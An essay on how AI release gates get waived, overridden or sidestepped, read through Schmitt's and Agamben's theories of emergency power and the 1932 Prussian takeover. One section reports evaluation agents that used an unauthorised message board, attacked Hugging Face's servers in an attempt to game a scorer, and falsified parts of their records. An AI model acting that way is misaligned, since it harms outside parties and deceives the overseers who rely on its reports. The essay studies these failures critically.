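# Sovereignty, the state of exception and the waiving of AI safety gates

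## What is an AI safety gate, and what does waiving one mean?

An AI safety gate is a test that an AI model must pass, or an approval it must receive, before its developer releases it or an organisation puts it to a given use. Developers and governments have set up gates for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a model that can repair software can usually also break into it, and one that tutors a biology student may be able to help somebody build a weapon. The people in charge of a gate, or people with power over them, can waive it by letting through a model that did not pass. Legal theorists have argued for a century about the same situation in constitutions, asking who may set the rules aside, when they may do so, and whether the rules come back afterwards.

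### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text and other data. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Staff test versions along the way, and the company often uses a model internally to write code or run experiments before anyone outside has seen it. Outside testers and selected customers usually get access next, followed by the public. The developer can stop at any of these steps by halting a training run, keeping a model off its own systems, or delaying a launch. It can also cut off access later, unless it has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model learned), because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

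AI developers set the oldest gates themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first set of rules in September 2023, and according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. A company usually sets a threshold of dangerous ability, tests for it, and promises particular safeguards once a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level is not deployed until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision.

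This gate led OpenAI to delay parts of the development and release of its Astra model in 2026 while it strengthened the protections. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without someone guiding each step. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. That may well be right, but it is OpenAI's judgement about its own product.

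Anthropic's gate has become looser. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the matching safeguards were in place. The current version (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to promise that it will follow those recommendations if others don't. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still firmly promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board and a separate trust must also approve when the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing anyway. GovAI, on balance,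 prefers honesty about such constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. That preference is reasonable, but the new policy leaves fewer points at which Anthropic's own rules would make it stop.

Government review before release is newer. In the United States it is formally voluntary. The Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides for developers to offer the government up to 30 days' early access and says it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind an unwilling developer. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release with developers' consent, and the US government's attitude affects whether they give it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration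 asked American companies not to share unreleased models with the institute and later withdrew the request.

Armed forces also have gates, which govern the use of a system more than its release. Before a military service fields a system, testers check that it works in realistic conditions and that its failures are tolerable. A model that millions of people already use could still fail these tests as a tool for picking targets. In the United States, statutes and departmental directives require much of this testing and bind the officials who buy and field the systems, though some of the rules specify who may waive them.

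Little in United States law could stop the civilian release of a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises laws passed in California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable in court. The developer may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission restrict a dangerous model's access to the market.

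*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026. According to the article, one proposal's licensing scheme is in effect a formal version of what the administration already does, which is a reason to be careful about calling the current practice "voluntary".

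### Four ways a gate can fail to hold

Heron is a hypothetical AI model. Its developer has a rule against releasing any model that breaks into more than 20 of 100 well-defended practice networks, and Heron breaks into 31.

Suppose the rule has a clause that lets the company's safety officer permit a limited release for defensive work, with written reasons and an end date. She signs the form, and three security firms get Heron for 90 days. This is a waiver, which is permission, given under a rule, not to meet one of its requirements. A waiver can be legitimate. Defenders might need Heron, and the form records who approved the release in case it goes badly.

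Without the clause, setting the requirement aside would be an override, because no rule would permit it. For example, the chief executive might order Heron's release anyway the day after a rival launches a similar model, or a security official might telephone and insist that a ministry must have it that night.

The company could also keep the result and raise the limit. Its board might decide that the practice networks were out of date and that 35 is a better limit than 20. Heron would then pass without having changed. Threshold changes are hard to judge because many are sensible. Anthropic (2026) lists the revisions to its own policy, including a May 2026 change to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". An older entry reports that Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version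 of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but the company still missed a requirement and then relaxed it. Outsiders know about this because Anthropic published the account.

Finally, the rule might cover only models that the company "offers to the public". The company keeps Heron in-house, where a thousand copies write code and run experiments. Nobody has waived, broken or amended the rule, because it never applied to Heron.

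An auditor looking for broken rules in these four cases would find only the override. The waiver leaves a form, the new threshold leaves a new document, and the definition may leave no record. Yet in all four cases people are running a model that failed the original test, so a count of waivers and violations is a poor measure of how reliably gates stop models that fail them.

Definitions can also lag behind the technology without anyone intending it. Many rules about release were written when a model inside a laboratory could do little harm, and that stopped being true in the summer of 2026.

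### The break-in at Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a long task without a person approving each step. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, with no access to the internet.

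Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. No human had directed the activity on the message board or the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

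Many of the agents had tasks with no solution, and their motive was to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for answers online. METR, which studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Either way the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get round. Some agents noted that the attack looked unauthorised but went ahead, while others refused to take part. People in the field call this misaligned AI, meaning a system that competently pursues something its developers did not want. No one has found that the agents acted out of malice towards Hugging Face.

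An internal research prototype, Heron in the last of the four cases, was behind most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it never intended to release the prototype, so a release gate did not apply to it. OpenAI's framework does require safeguards during development at the Critical level, but OpenAI first gave a model that label in September, when it announced its findings on Astra.

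OpenAI had also switched off safeguards on purpose. There is a decent reason to do this in a capability test, since a model that refuses to hack will look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone who had got past the refusals. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software that reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm need not affect the score. OpenAI's monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but METR's investigation did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

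An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security team inadvertently wiped the message board when it rebuilt the service. The evaluations then resumed. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the board or what it meant, so whoever restarted the tests lacked the most important fact. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

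METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators had AI agents read much of the material because it was so long, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified part of the record. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but anyone deciding whether a model is safe will be relying on records of this kind.

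The harm was modest, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The agents' own developer was using them, which makes the incident a counterexample to a common objection to release gates, that a model does nothing dangerous unless a bad person gets hold of it. If that objection were true, waiving a gate for trusted users would carry little risk.

### Two questions about power

Nobody at OpenAI had to declare an emergency for those tests to run unmonitored, but two theorists of emergency power wrote about what happens when somebody does declare one. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign in 1922 as whoever decides on the exception, when a government suspends ordinary law in the name of an emergency. He thought no rule can spell out in advance what will count as an emergency or what to do about it, so some person has to decide. The Italian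 philosopher Giorgio Agamben took up the idea decades later and argued that governments now use the exception as a normal way of governing. He claimed that measures officials adopt for a crisis outlast it, until people can no longer easily tell the exception from the rule.

For release gates, the questions are whether the people who control frontier AI or state security would override the review of a dangerous model if the stakes looked high enough, and who would actually make that decision. It could be elected officials, security agencies, company leaders, judges, or whoever controls the information those people receive, which may by then include the AI systems themselves.

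## What did Schmitt mean by saying that the sovereign decides on the exception?

Schmitt (1922) defined the sovereign in *Political Theology*: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He was then a young law professor in the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that lasted from 1919 to 1933. The German phrase can mean both deciding that there is an emergency and deciding what to do about it, and Schmitt meant both. In a true exception, somebody with unlimited authority suspends the entire legal order while the state itself continues. A curfew or a routine emergency decree doesn't necessarily qualify.

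Schmitt was arguing against jurists who hoped to do without sovereigns. Hugo Krabbe, a Dutch scholar, held that citizens of a modern state are no longer ruled by persons but by laws. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who became Schmitt's most important opponent, held that the state and the legal order are the same thing. He pictured a hierarchy of rules, each made valid by a higher one, with a basic rule at the top where older theories had put a king. Schmitt thought this picture left out the people who make the rules work, and that an emergency would show who they were.

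### From emergency to sovereign

The argument of the first chapter goes roughly like this:

1. Legal rules work only in a fairly normal situation.
2. Nobody can list in advance every emergency that might destroy that situation, or every measure that might restore it.
3. So somebody has to decide whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.
4. The law cannot limit what that person does in the emergency.
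5. Whoever makes the decision is the sovereign.

Schmitt's claim that rules need a normal situation is mostly a factual one. He wrote, "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos." A law that calls an election within sixty days depends on polling stations being open and voters being able to reach them safely. If they can't, officials can follow the law to the letter and still get a result that doesn't show what voters want. Schmitt seems right about this, but most emergencies are partial. Courts sit and people pay their taxes through most wars, and a government that has to suspend the building code in one flooded province doesn't need to suspend the constitution.

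The claim about foresight is also factual, and hard to deny. Schmitt concluded from it that the most a constitution can do is name the person who may act. That goes too far, because a rule can limit people without predicting what they will face. It can set an end date for the emergency, let parliament call it off, or forbid torture. Schmitt knew about limits of this sort and granted that they make the question of sovereignty less pressing. He denied that they get rid of it, presumably because somebody could still decide to ignore them.

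Somebody must decide on the exception, but it doesn't follow that one person must. Schmitt relied here on the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who argued that if a prince had to consult a senate before suspending a law, prince and people would take turns ruling, which he thought absurd. Schmitt admired him for reducing the matter to an either/or. But a constitution can let one body declare an emergency and another end it. That may be slow, and in a bad enough crisis it may be fatal, but it isn't absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* raises a related difficulty. In many western democracies nobody seems able to suspend the law as a whole, and it would be odd to conclude that these countries have no legal order.

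The claim that emergency power has no limits is a claim about law, and it is the weakest part of Schmitt's argument. Nobody can write down in advance what an emergency will require, but it doesn't follow that the person in charge may do anything. Schmitt also has to assume that any limit might destroy the state, and that the state's survival matters more than its law. He did believe something like this, and wrote that the state suspends the law by a right of self-preservation. But this is a judgement about what matters most, and people who would rather run a greater risk of defeat than allow torture can reject it without misunderstanding how laws work.

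Schmitt's definition is misleading because it doesn't distinguish between having a legal right to declare an emergency and being able to enforce the declaration. On the encyclopedia's reading, practical ability is what counts, whether or not the constitution recognises it. But Schmitt also insisted that the sovereign's decision belongs to law, even though the sovereign "stands outside the normally valid legal system". Much of the theory's persuasive force comes from switching between these two meanings of sovereignty. If sovereignty is an ability, identifying the sovereign is a question of fact, and being identified gives nobody any rights. If it is a legal authority, it is fair to ask where it came from and on what terms.

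### Why ordinary law needs a decision too

The second chapter of *Political Theology* argues that everyday law contains a small version of the sovereign's decision. This is meant to answer readers who accept the argument so far but think that sovereigns matter only about once a century.

A rule guides decisions, but someone has to decide how it applies to each case. Heron's developer had a rule about breaking into more than 20 of 100 "well-defended" practice networks. Suppose one of the networks had an old laptop attached, and the safety officer and the head of sales disagree about whether it was well defended. Rereading the rule won't resolve their disagreement, so someone has to make the final decision, and the phrase "well-defended" doesn't establish who that is.

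Schmitt added that a final ruling binds even when it is wrong, as when a court of last resort misreads a statute. The ruling's force can't come from the statute the court misread, so some of it must come from the court's position. He wrote that, from the standpoint of the rules, "the decision emanates from nothingness". He coined the term "decisionist" for thinkers who grasped this. Decisionism is the view that legal order ultimately rests on a decision that no rule fully determines.

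Schmitt's model was Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who held that authority, not truth, makes the law. Hobbes mocked the idea that one abstract power could rule over another. He pointed out that saddle-making serves riding, but nobody thinks every saddler must therefore obey every rider. Schmitt concluded that talk of "the rule of law" always hides some person who gives orders.

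The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that legal systems also contain rules about who decides. Heron's developer can write that the safety officer has the last word on what counts as well defended. A statute can give a court the last word in the same way, and a constitution can authorize the statute. Schmitt can still ask who interprets the constitution, and who decided that. The chain has to stop somewhere. Kelsen stopped it with a basic rule and Schmitt with a decision, but in practice it seems to stop with many officials who go along with the arrangement. The second chapter does establish that every legal system needs people with the final say on particular questions. The laptop and saddle examples don't support the much bigger conclusion that one person has the final say on everything.

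### Two kinds of dictatorship

A year earlier, Schmitt had written more cautiously about emergency power. His *Dictatorship* (1921), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, traces the history of dictatorship from Rome. The republic gave a dictator power for a limited time to carry out a task, and he could use force outside the law to save the constitution. The absolute monarchs of early modern Europe later gave similar powers to commissars, who acted in the monarch's name and had no authority of their own. Schmitt called this commissarial dictatorship, meaning emergency rule under a mandate to restore the existing order. He gave Lincoln in the American Civil War as an example.

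The governments of the French Revolution also ruled by emergency methods, but they weren't trying to restore the old constitution. They said they were preparing for a new one, in the name of the French people. This is sovereign dictatorship, which suspends the existing order to create another. Such a ruler has no mandate to show, since the old constitution has gone and the new one doesn't exist yet. He can only claim that the people support him, and they have no procedure for contradicting him.

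The distinction between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship is useful because outsiders can check whether a commissarial dictator has done his job. If the emergency ends with the old constitution destroyed, he has failed, whatever he says. Outsiders can't judge a sovereign dictator this way because he decides what his job is.

This distinction is less prominent in *Political Theology*, and commentators disagree about how much that matters. The political theorist John McCormick concludes that the later book repudiates much of what was valuable in the earlier one, and reads the change as a move from conservatism towards fascism. Tracy Strong, who discusses McCormick in the foreword to *Political Theology*, thinks this goes too far. In Strong's reading, the first book is about dictatorship and the second is about what underlies both kinds of dictatorship. George Schwab, who translated *Political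 Theology*, points out that Schmitt still thought of the German president as a commissar, able to suspend the constitution but not to abolish it.

Strong and Schwab may well be right about what Schmitt intended, but McCormick's reading captures something about the effect. The Roman dictator was tolerable because someone else appointed him and his term was limited. The 1922 definition includes neither condition. Schmitt's sovereign also decides whether the situation has returned to normal, and therefore when to give up the emergency powers.

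### Article 48 and the takeover of Prussia

Schmitt spent years arguing about Article 48, the emergency clause of the Weimar constitution. Its first paragraph let the president compel any German state to carry out its duties to the Reich, the national state. Its second let him take the "necessary measures", with the help of the armed forces if needed, when public security and order were considerably disturbed or endangered. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven listed basic rights. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, at once, and withdraw the measures if it told him to. In form, Article 48 is closer to a waiver than to an override, because the constitution itself permitted the departure from its rules.

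Most jurists thought the waiver let the president suspend the seven listed rights but required him to respect the rest of the constitution. Schmitt argued from the drafting history that separate committees had written the sentence about measures and the sentence about rights. As Schwab explains in the introduction to *Political Theology*, Schmitt read the list as limiting which basic rights the president could suspend, but not what else he could do. This is a respectable legal argument, but it persuaded few of his colleagues.

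By 1932 the clause had become a routine means of governing. No majority in the Reichstag had been willing to support a government since 1930, so chancellors governed by presidential decree. (Agamben would later treat this kind of drift as normal for emergency powers.) The first of these chancellors, Heinrich Brüning, at least had the tacit support of the democratic parties. At the end of May 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg replaced him with Franz von Papen, an ultra-conservative who wanted to be free of those parties and hoped for Nazi support. The legal theorist Vinx writes in *The Guardian of the Constitution* that Papen's government dissolved the Reichstag and lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force.

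Nazis, communists and police then fought in the streets of Altona, a Prussian town. On 20 July Papen used a decree that Hindenburg had drawn up some days earlier to depose the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, and replace it with federal commissioners. The decree invoked both paragraphs of Article 48, on the stated grounds that order had broken down and that Prussia had violated its duties to the Reich. It didn't specify which duties.

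The case for intervention had some merit. Prussia's Social Democratic prime minister, Otto Braun, had lost his majority in April but stayed on as a caretaker, because the old parliament had changed its rules just before the election to require an absolute majority to choose a successor. Some members of his own government weren't opposed in principle to a federal commissioner for the police, and Brüning had considered appointing one, partly to keep the police out of Nazi hands. But Papen took over the whole government, and Vinx describes his real aim as wresting Prussia from the Social Democrats. The takeover also promised to ease police pressure on the Nazis.

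The Prussian ministers chose to sue rather than resist by force. The case went to the Staatsgerichtshof in Leipzig, a special tribunal for disputes between the Reich and the states. Several other states supported Prussia because they feared for their own independence. Schmitt appeared as counsel for the Reich.

In *Prussia contra Reich*, his closing statement to the court, Schmitt (1932) presented the takeover as a temporary suspension of a caretaker government, carried out under powers that the constitution gave the president. He thus defended it as the work of a commissar, and not, as *Political Theology* might suggest, as a sovereign decision that left the judges nothing to decide. His main argument concerned who was entitled to speak for Prussia. If the president had lawfully installed a new government, then that government represented Prussia, and the ministers he had removed could appear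 in court only by a procedural fiction. The argument is neat, but it has the ugly consequence that the more thorough a takeover is, the fewer people have standing to challenge it.

Schmitt compared the old government to a fox that had been put in charge of a henhouse and then appealed to the independence of the garden. He said that nationwide political parties might capture a state, and that the president might have to protect the state from them. Towards the end somebody interrupted him by shouting "Situational jurisprudence!" The insult was apt, because he had written ten years earlier that all law is "situational law".

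On 25 October 1932, the court ruled partly for each side. It found that Prussia had violated no duty to the Reich, and that the Reich could not permanently remove the ministers or take over all the powers of a Prussian government. It also held that the Reich could temporarily take control of Prussia's administration to protect public security. According to Wikipedia's *State Court for the German Reich*, the old ministers kept representing Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, while the commissioner ruled inside Prussia.

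Observers at the time disagreed about who had won. The Spectator (1932) took the verdict as proof that even the "indispensable" Article 48 had its limits. The United Press Association's wire report from Berlin, *Upheld by the Court*, described the result as a legal basis for three governments side by side. With hindsight, the chronology in Weimarer Republik's *October 1932* seems closest to the truth in holding that the ruling in effect validated the takeover, because the commissioners carried on with their work.

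### What the Prussian case does for Schmitt

Much of this supports Schmitt's view. In July somebody had to decide whether Prussia was in an emergency and what to do about it. Papen and Hindenburg did so, and the commissioners had been in office for three months by the time the court ruled. The court accepted that there was a real danger to public order, even though Papen's own government had helped to create it by letting the SA back onto the streets. The president was also responsible for enforcing the court's judgments, so a ruling wholly in Prussia's favour would have depended on Hindenburg to reverse his own actions.

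But the case fits the theory badly in other ways. Papen cited an article rather than announcing that the legal order was suspended. He sent lawyers to Leipzig to defend his reading, and they lost in part. The court told the Reich it could keep Prussia for now but not for good, which is roughly what the city told the fire chief. Whatever one thinks of their courage, the judges set a legal limit on emergency power without having to foresee every emergency.

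It is also surprisingly hard to say who the sovereign was. Hindenburg drew up the decree and Papen used it. The Prussian ministers had a police force and decided not to fight. Had they fought and won, the definition would have picked out somebody else. That makes it a good way of naming the winner afterwards and a poor way of finding the sovereign beforehand. (Schmitt came back to the people around the decider in a dialogue of 1954 on access to power.)

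Schmitt might reply that the takeover of Prussia wasn't a full exception, since most German law stayed in force. By his own standard that is correct. But if only the total suspension of law counts, his theory explains little about the emergencies governments usually declare, which are partial and presented as legal. If Prussia does count, then a court can limit the sovereign's power.

The takeover also failed to restore a normal situation, its supposed purpose. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring became a federal commissioner in Prussia and took over the machinery that Papen had seized. Vinx recounts Joseph Goebbels's joke that Papen had purged the Prussian state of republicans so thoroughly that he had left the Nazis nothing to do. It would be unfair to say that Schmitt planned this. Schwab points out that in 1932 Schmitt wanted to deny extreme parties, including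 the Nazis, an equal chance at power, and looked to Hindenburg to save the state. But Schmitt had helped to give Hindenburg an unusually powerful tool, and six months after the takeover Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor.

### Who should guard the constitution?

The lawyers in Leipzig were continuing an argument that Schmitt and Kelsen had carried on in print for three years. Kelsen had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and sat until 1929 on the constitutional court it created, which could strike down legislation. In *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication* (1929), he described the work of a constitutional court as "a judicial guarantee of the constitution", and he wanted Germany to have such a court.

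Kelsen starts from the hierarchy of rules. A judge who sentences a thief applies a statute, and the parliament that passed the statute applied the constitution. Both have some discretion, and parliament has far more, but the difference is one of degree. Everyone agrees that a higher court may check whether the judge stayed within the statute, so a court should also be able to check whether parliament or the president stayed within the constitution. Vinx reports Kelsen as arguing that if nobody can check this, the constitution is second-rate law.

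This concerns the central claim of Schmitt's theory, because an emergency decree is also an act within the legal hierarchy. Article 48 authorises the president to issue it, but only under certain conditions. If the constitution requires that public order be considerably disturbed or endangered, a court can review whether it was.

Schmitt replied in *The Guardian of the Constitution* (1931). He argued that constitutional provisions are often so vague that reasonable people disagree about what they require. Judges who settle such disputes are making political choices rather than applying the law, and a court that does this openly brings politics into the courtroom without making the constitution any less political. He didn't trust parliament with the task either, since he thought its parties pursued sectional interests and could no longer speak for the people as a whole, so he was left with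 the president. According to *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*, Schmitt believed that the core of a constitution expresses the identity a people has chosen for itself, so only the people, or a political authority speaking in their name, may authoritatively interpret its basic principles.

Kelsen answered the same year in a review called "Who Ought to be the Guardian of the Constitution?" He thought Schmitt had an absurd picture of an ordinary judge as a machine into which one drops a statute and a set of facts. All judges use discretion, so using it can't disqualify constitutional judges. He also thought Schmitt's proposal resembled that of nineteenth-century monarchists, who had called the king the natural guardian of the constitution. That arrangement left the constitution unprotected against the king, who was best placed to break it.

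The point about discretion is especially awkward for Schmitt because he had argued in 1922 that every legal decision, even the most routine, contains something that no rule supplies. If that is true, he can't object that a constitutional court would have to decide things that no rule settles, because every judge in Germany already did so in ordinary cases.

In Leipzig, Schmitt told the judges that no one disputed that the court guarded the constitution, but that it did so only as a court does. He argued that a constitution is also political and needs political decisions, and that for those its guardian was the president, who had discretion "within certain boundaries". This position is more moderate than that of *Political Theology* but less stable, because someone has to decide where the boundaries are. If the court decides, Kelsen is mostly right, and if the president decides, the boundaries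 don't meaningfully limit him.

According to *Guarding the Guardians* in The New Rambler, neither Schmitt nor Kelsen liked the verdict. Schmitt thought the court should never have reviewed the substance of the decree. Kelsen thought the court was too deferential to the president and so failed to annul the legal effects of a decree it seemed to regard as unconstitutional. He believed a proper constitutional court would have avoided the muddle.

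Kelsen has the stronger argument on the legal question. Emergency powers usually come from some rule, and judges can compare what an official did with what the rule allows. Present-day lawyers have taken this reply much further. Schmitt has the stronger argument about what happens after a court rules. A stronger court could have written a clearer judgment, but it would still have needed Hindenburg to carry it out. However, a president who suspends the law also depends on soldiers and civil servants to obey him, and Schmitt's theory doesn't explain why they would obey a president more readily than a court. Whom they obey depends on who they believe has the right to give the order, and the law strongly influences such beliefs.

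An article in the magazine Justice goes further and says that a major defect of the Weimar Republic was that no legal body could review what the president did under Article 48, which it blames partly on theorists like Schmitt. The Prussian ruling shows that the claim about review is a little too strong, but the Leipzig tribunal could hear a case against the Reich only when the other party was a state. When the Reichstag Fire Decree suspended freedom of expression and other basic civil liberties on 28 February 1933, the federal government already controlled Prussia, the largest state and the one that had brought the earlier case.

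### Schmitt and the Nazi regime

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in May 1933 and by November held a leading post in its association of jurists. When Hitler had political opponents murdered in the summer of 1934, Schmitt defended the killings in an essay called "The Führer Protects the Law", writing that "the Führer's deed was genuine jurisdiction". He took part in the campaign to drive Jewish scholars out of German law faculties and legal institutions. Kelsen lost his post at Cologne, and Strong writes in the foreword to *Political Theology* that Schmitt was apparently involved. The second edition of that book, also published in these years, omitted the favourable references to a former friend of Schmitt's who was Jewish.

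His influence ended in 1936, after an SS newspaper attacked him as an opportunist who had joined the cause late. He kept his chair in Berlin until 1945. The Allies detained and questioned him but never charged him. He did not return to university teaching and died unrepentant in 1985.

Scholars disagree about whether this discredits the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two camps. Joseph Bendersky and Schwab, among others, hold that the Weimar writings stand apart from what came later. On this view Schmitt was an ambitious man who made disgraceful compromises, and his earlier work is a serious analysis of what a constitution needs to survive. He had not supported the Nazis before they took power, and Schwab explains his conduct partly by a conviction that one should support whatever authority is legally in place. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman, among others,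 see continuity between Schmitt's ideas of law and sovereignty and fascism. Pandolfini agrees with them in *Carl Schmitt (1888-1985)*, a short biography from 2026, saying the connection "was not accidental". Schmitt seems to have seen some continuity in the events. His *Gesammelte Schriften 1933–1936* includes a look back over "a year of German politics", from 20 July 1932, the date of the Prussian takeover, to Hitler, whom the title calls the first German people's chancellor.

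Parts of Schmitt's theory hold up even for readers who reject his politics. No one can list every emergency in advance, and Kelsen's followers need an answer to that problem as much as anyone. The observation that somebody must decide is politically neutral, and people who want to prevent the abuse of emergency powers have good reason to study it.

The claim that the decider has no legal limits is a separate one. In 1932 Schmitt still told a court that there were limits on the president's power. Two years later he described Hitler as both lawmaker and supreme judge, which left no limits on him. *Political Theology* didn't require Schmitt to take that step, but it gave him no grounds for refusing it. Someone who believes that the sovereign decides what counts as an emergency, what to do about it and when it has ended can still call Hitler's murders wicked or stupid, but will find it much harder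 to explain why they were illegal.

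## How does an exception become permanent, according to Agamben?

Schmitt wrote mainly about who may declare an emergency, and much less about what happens when nobody ends it. In *State of Exception*, Agamben (2005) argues that emergency measures became a normal technique of government during the twentieth century, in democracies as well as dictatorships. In the extreme case, Nazi Germany, Hitler never revoked the Reichstag Fire Decree of 1933, so Agamben counts the whole Third Reich as a state of exception that lasted twelve years.

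The book combines a history of emergency powers with a theory of what law is. Readers can, and probably should, accept much of the history without accepting the theory.

### Force of law without law

Jurists had usually placed the state of exception either inside the law or outside it. *Legalizing Lawlessness* (Humphreys, 2006), a long review of Agamben's book, sets out both positions. Some jurists hold that necessity is a source of law, so a constitution can provide for the suspension of rights. Human rights treaties now work this way by letting a state suspend some of its duties during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". Other jurists think that courts can't control a government in a real emergency, and that courts that try will only learn to stretch ordinary rights. They would rather let the government act outside the law temporarily and then return to it.

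Agamben rejects both positions and places the exception in a "zone of indifference" where the inside and outside of the legal order blur. During an emergency, some laws remain valid although officials don't apply them, and people obey orders that aren't laws as if they were. The French constitution of 1791 used the phrase "force of law" to mean that not even the king could repeal or alter what the assembly had passed. Lawyers also use it for government decrees that bind people like statutes. In the state of exception, according to Agamben, this binding force is separated from the law, and anyone strong enough can claim it. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, constantly repeated that the Führer's words had the force of law.

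Agamben's model is the *iustitium* of the Roman republic, a standstill of the law that the authorities could proclaim in a grave crisis. Magistrates could then put citizens to death without the usual judgment by the people. Historians have asked whether a magistrate who killed someone during the standstill could be charged with homicide afterwards. Agamben thinks the usual legal categories don't apply, because the magistrate was not applying, breaking or making law. He also denies, for a related reason, that Hitler was technically a dictator. A Roman dictator held an office under a law, whereas Hitler was a lawfully appointed chancellor who left the Weimar constitution in place and built a second, unofficial structure beside it.

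This describes Nazi Germany well but democracies less well, because their emergency decrees usually rest on a statute. In February 1918 the French parliament gave the government almost unlimited power to regulate the food trade by decree. But a grocer who broke one of the decrees could look up the law behind it, and parliament could repeal that law. Agamben tends to treat such delegation as an early stage of the same process. That claim needs an argument, but he mostly just points out that the two cases are similar.

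### Benjamin's thesis and the break with Schmitt

The German Jewish critic Walter Benjamin wrote his theses on the concept of history in 1940, shortly before he died while fleeing the Nazis. In the eighth, he argued that anyone who looks at the past from the side of the oppressed will see that the state of exception is the normal condition. He added that the task was therefore to bring about a *real* state of exception, which would help in the struggle against fascism.

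Agamben uses the thesis that exceptions become permanent against Schmitt. Schmitt defends suspending the law on the grounds that it restores the conditions in which law can work, which assumes a difference between the emergency and normal times. If the emergency never ends, there are no normal times to restore, and his defence fails. This is the best argument in the book, though it doesn't prove that exceptions do become permanent.

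The two men also want different things. Schmitt wants to keep emergency and law connected, almost regardless of the consequences, while Agamben follows Benjamin in wanting to cut the connection. In a 1921 essay, Benjamin had imagined a violence that would neither make law nor preserve it. Agamben reads Schmitt's theory of sovereignty as a reply that brings even lawless violence back under the state by putting the emergency in the hands of a sovereign. Agamben does not ask for a return to the rule of law, because he thinks law has "contaminated" politics, and he hopes to open a space for human action that law doesn't govern. He warns that if one person holds both the power to suspend the law and the power to apply it, and the exception becomes the rule, the system will turn into "a killing machine".

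It is hard to know what anyone should do about this. Humphreys, who admires the book, calls it "as gnomic as it is compelling", and Agamben doesn't explain who would protect a prisoner in a space without law. His method also has a problem. He had earlier called the camp the fundamental political model of the West. In *The exemplary exception*, Norris points out that Agamben treats examples and exceptions as having the same structure, and that he accepts Schmitt's view that no rule governs the decision on an exception. Choosing the camp as the example would then be another decision without reasons, which readers could only obey or oppose. Agamben's best reply is that he has historical reasons for the choice. That is fair, but it makes his case depend on the history.

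### The historical evidence

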